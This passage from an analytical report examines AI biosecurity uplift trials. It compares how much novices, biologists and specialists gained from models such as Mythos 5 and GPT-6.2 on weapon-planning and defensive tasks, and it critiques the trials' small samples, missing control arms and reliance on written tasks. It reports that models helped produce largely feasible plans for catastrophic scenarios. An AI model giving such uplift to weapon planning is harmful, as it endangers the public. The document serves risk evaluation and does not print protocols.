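With Opus 4, uplift was 2.53 times for novices and 1.82 times for biologists. Novices also had the higher figure with Sonnet 3.7, at 1.53 times compared with 1.32. The figure of 1.97 times for biologists is less comparable with the novices' 2.53 because it does not come from Opus 4.

The two tiers did different tasks, with different scoring guides. In the control arms, which had no AI, novices averaged 25% on the weapon-acquisition plan, and biologists with doctorates averaged about 27% on the virus protocol. The biologists surely had more expertise than the novices, so their task must have been much harder or the grading much stricter. A ratio between two scores on one test therefore can't show which tier would have gained more on the other.

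Anthropic also changed its labels. It called the biologists in the Opus 4.5 trial "experts", but in the Mythos 5 card it described PhD chemists as "non-expert", apparently because they didn't specialise in weapons. The same card refers to "non-expert teams" that each had a PhD biologist, someone with operational expertise and a highly skilled AI user. Every member of those teams would have been in the top tier of several trials in this field.

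### Specialists and generalists with the same model

Some of Anthropic's exercises gave the same problem to people with different amounts of relevant expertise. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reported that ten PhD-level biologists using the model failed to produce a plan without critical shortcomings for a catastrophic scenario. Red-teamers with specialist knowledge of virology or weapons defence consistently produced largely feasible plans for the same kind of scenario. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model multiplies people's existing abilities.

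The result fits Esvelt's suggestion that AI will first help people who already understand a danger. But the specialists judged the feasibility of their own plans, while independent graders judged the biologists'. Neither group had a control arm, so the specialists' plans might have been nearly as good without the model.

Anthropic compared specialists with generalists in a trial of Mythos 5 on a defensive problem. Six teams, each made up of a PhD biologist and a language model expert, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic wrote that this suggests the model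 had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

In September, Anthropic reported a repeat of the trial using Mythos 5.1, with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, though graders couldn't reliably tell which teams were which, and the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. Specialists still noticed things the model had missed, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that act on connected pathways.

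Samples of five and six teams are too small to estimate the size of any remaining gap well. If specialists and generalists were equally good, the top two of six teams would both be generalists one time in five. The reversal between June and September could easily be due to chance too.

There was also no team without AI in either exercise, so the results don't show whether generalists gained more from the model than specialists did. If specialists would have done much better than generalists with only the internet, the model closed a large gap and generalists gained more. But the problem may have been so new that a specialist's knowledge helped little in 16 hours, which would have left little gap to close. Graders estimated that the June plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and seven of the nine September participants said the task would have been impossible without it,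 but these are opinions rather than measurements.

#### When the model does most of the work

In the Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic also ran the model on its own, with extra software tools. Those five runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the 4.3 averaged by biologists using the model. If people mostly hand in what the model produced, everyone in the AI arm ends up at roughly the same level. Uplift is then the model's score minus what the person could do alone, so it is larger for people who start lower. For example, if the model alone scores 60, novices alone score 10 and experts alone score 40, novices gain 50 points and experts gain 20.

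Experts gain more than this if they can improve on the model's work, and Anthropic's evidence suggests that they sometimes can. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Some Anthropic staff with science backgrounds tried the red-team exercise and found that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that got useful answers. Reviewers of Mythos 5 reported that in chemistry, too, people with more expertise got more from the model.

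Users may not be able to judge how much a model helps them. Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helps most where the user knows least, but one of them warned that this could be an illusion, because people find it harder to spot errors outside their own field. A trial that asks participants how much the AI helped would be open to the same illusion, which would be strongest among novices.

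These uncontrolled comparisons have become important evidence. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, most of Anthropic's case that the model cannot replace world-leading specialists depends on weaknesses the model showed in red-teaming by experts and non-experts. Anthropic has also said it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier.

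Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which OpenAI asked two leading pandemic scientists to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge who is looking for ideas. The scientists gave the GPT-6.2 Astra model short, open-ended prompts and found it weak at coming up with new threats. Scientists imitating beginners can still recognise a good answer, so a test like this probably overstates what a beginner would get from the same model. A reassuring result is therefore easier to apply to beginners than an alarming one would be.

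### What written tasks leave out

Apart from Meta's hacking challenges, every comparison of tiers described here used written work. As of spring 2026, nobody had published a laboratory trial that measured uplift for experienced people, so the evidence on experts is about plans and protocols.

Experienced people can do more with a good plan, which may distort comparisons between tiers. Anthropic stresses that there is a large gap between writing even a perfect protocol for its virus task and carrying it out, which is difficult even for experts. Its reviewers of Mythos 5 noted that only trained chemists could follow some of the model's instructions for producing chemicals on a larger scale.

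Suppose AI raises the share of sound plans from 20% to 40% among both novices and experts. A written trial would measure a 20-point uplift in both tiers. If experts succeed with a sound plan 50% of the time and novices 5%, the share who complete the work would rise from 10% to 20% for experts and from 1% to 2% for novices. The risk ratio is still 2 for both, but the risk difference is ten times as large for experts.

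The calculation assumes that AI helps only with the plan. A model that could also troubleshoot lab work might raise the novices' one-in-twenty chance, since they have the most to learn there, or it might help experts more, since they can describe what went wrong. Written trials can't show which group would benefit more, and the Active Site subgroup results are too imprecise to answer the question even among novices.
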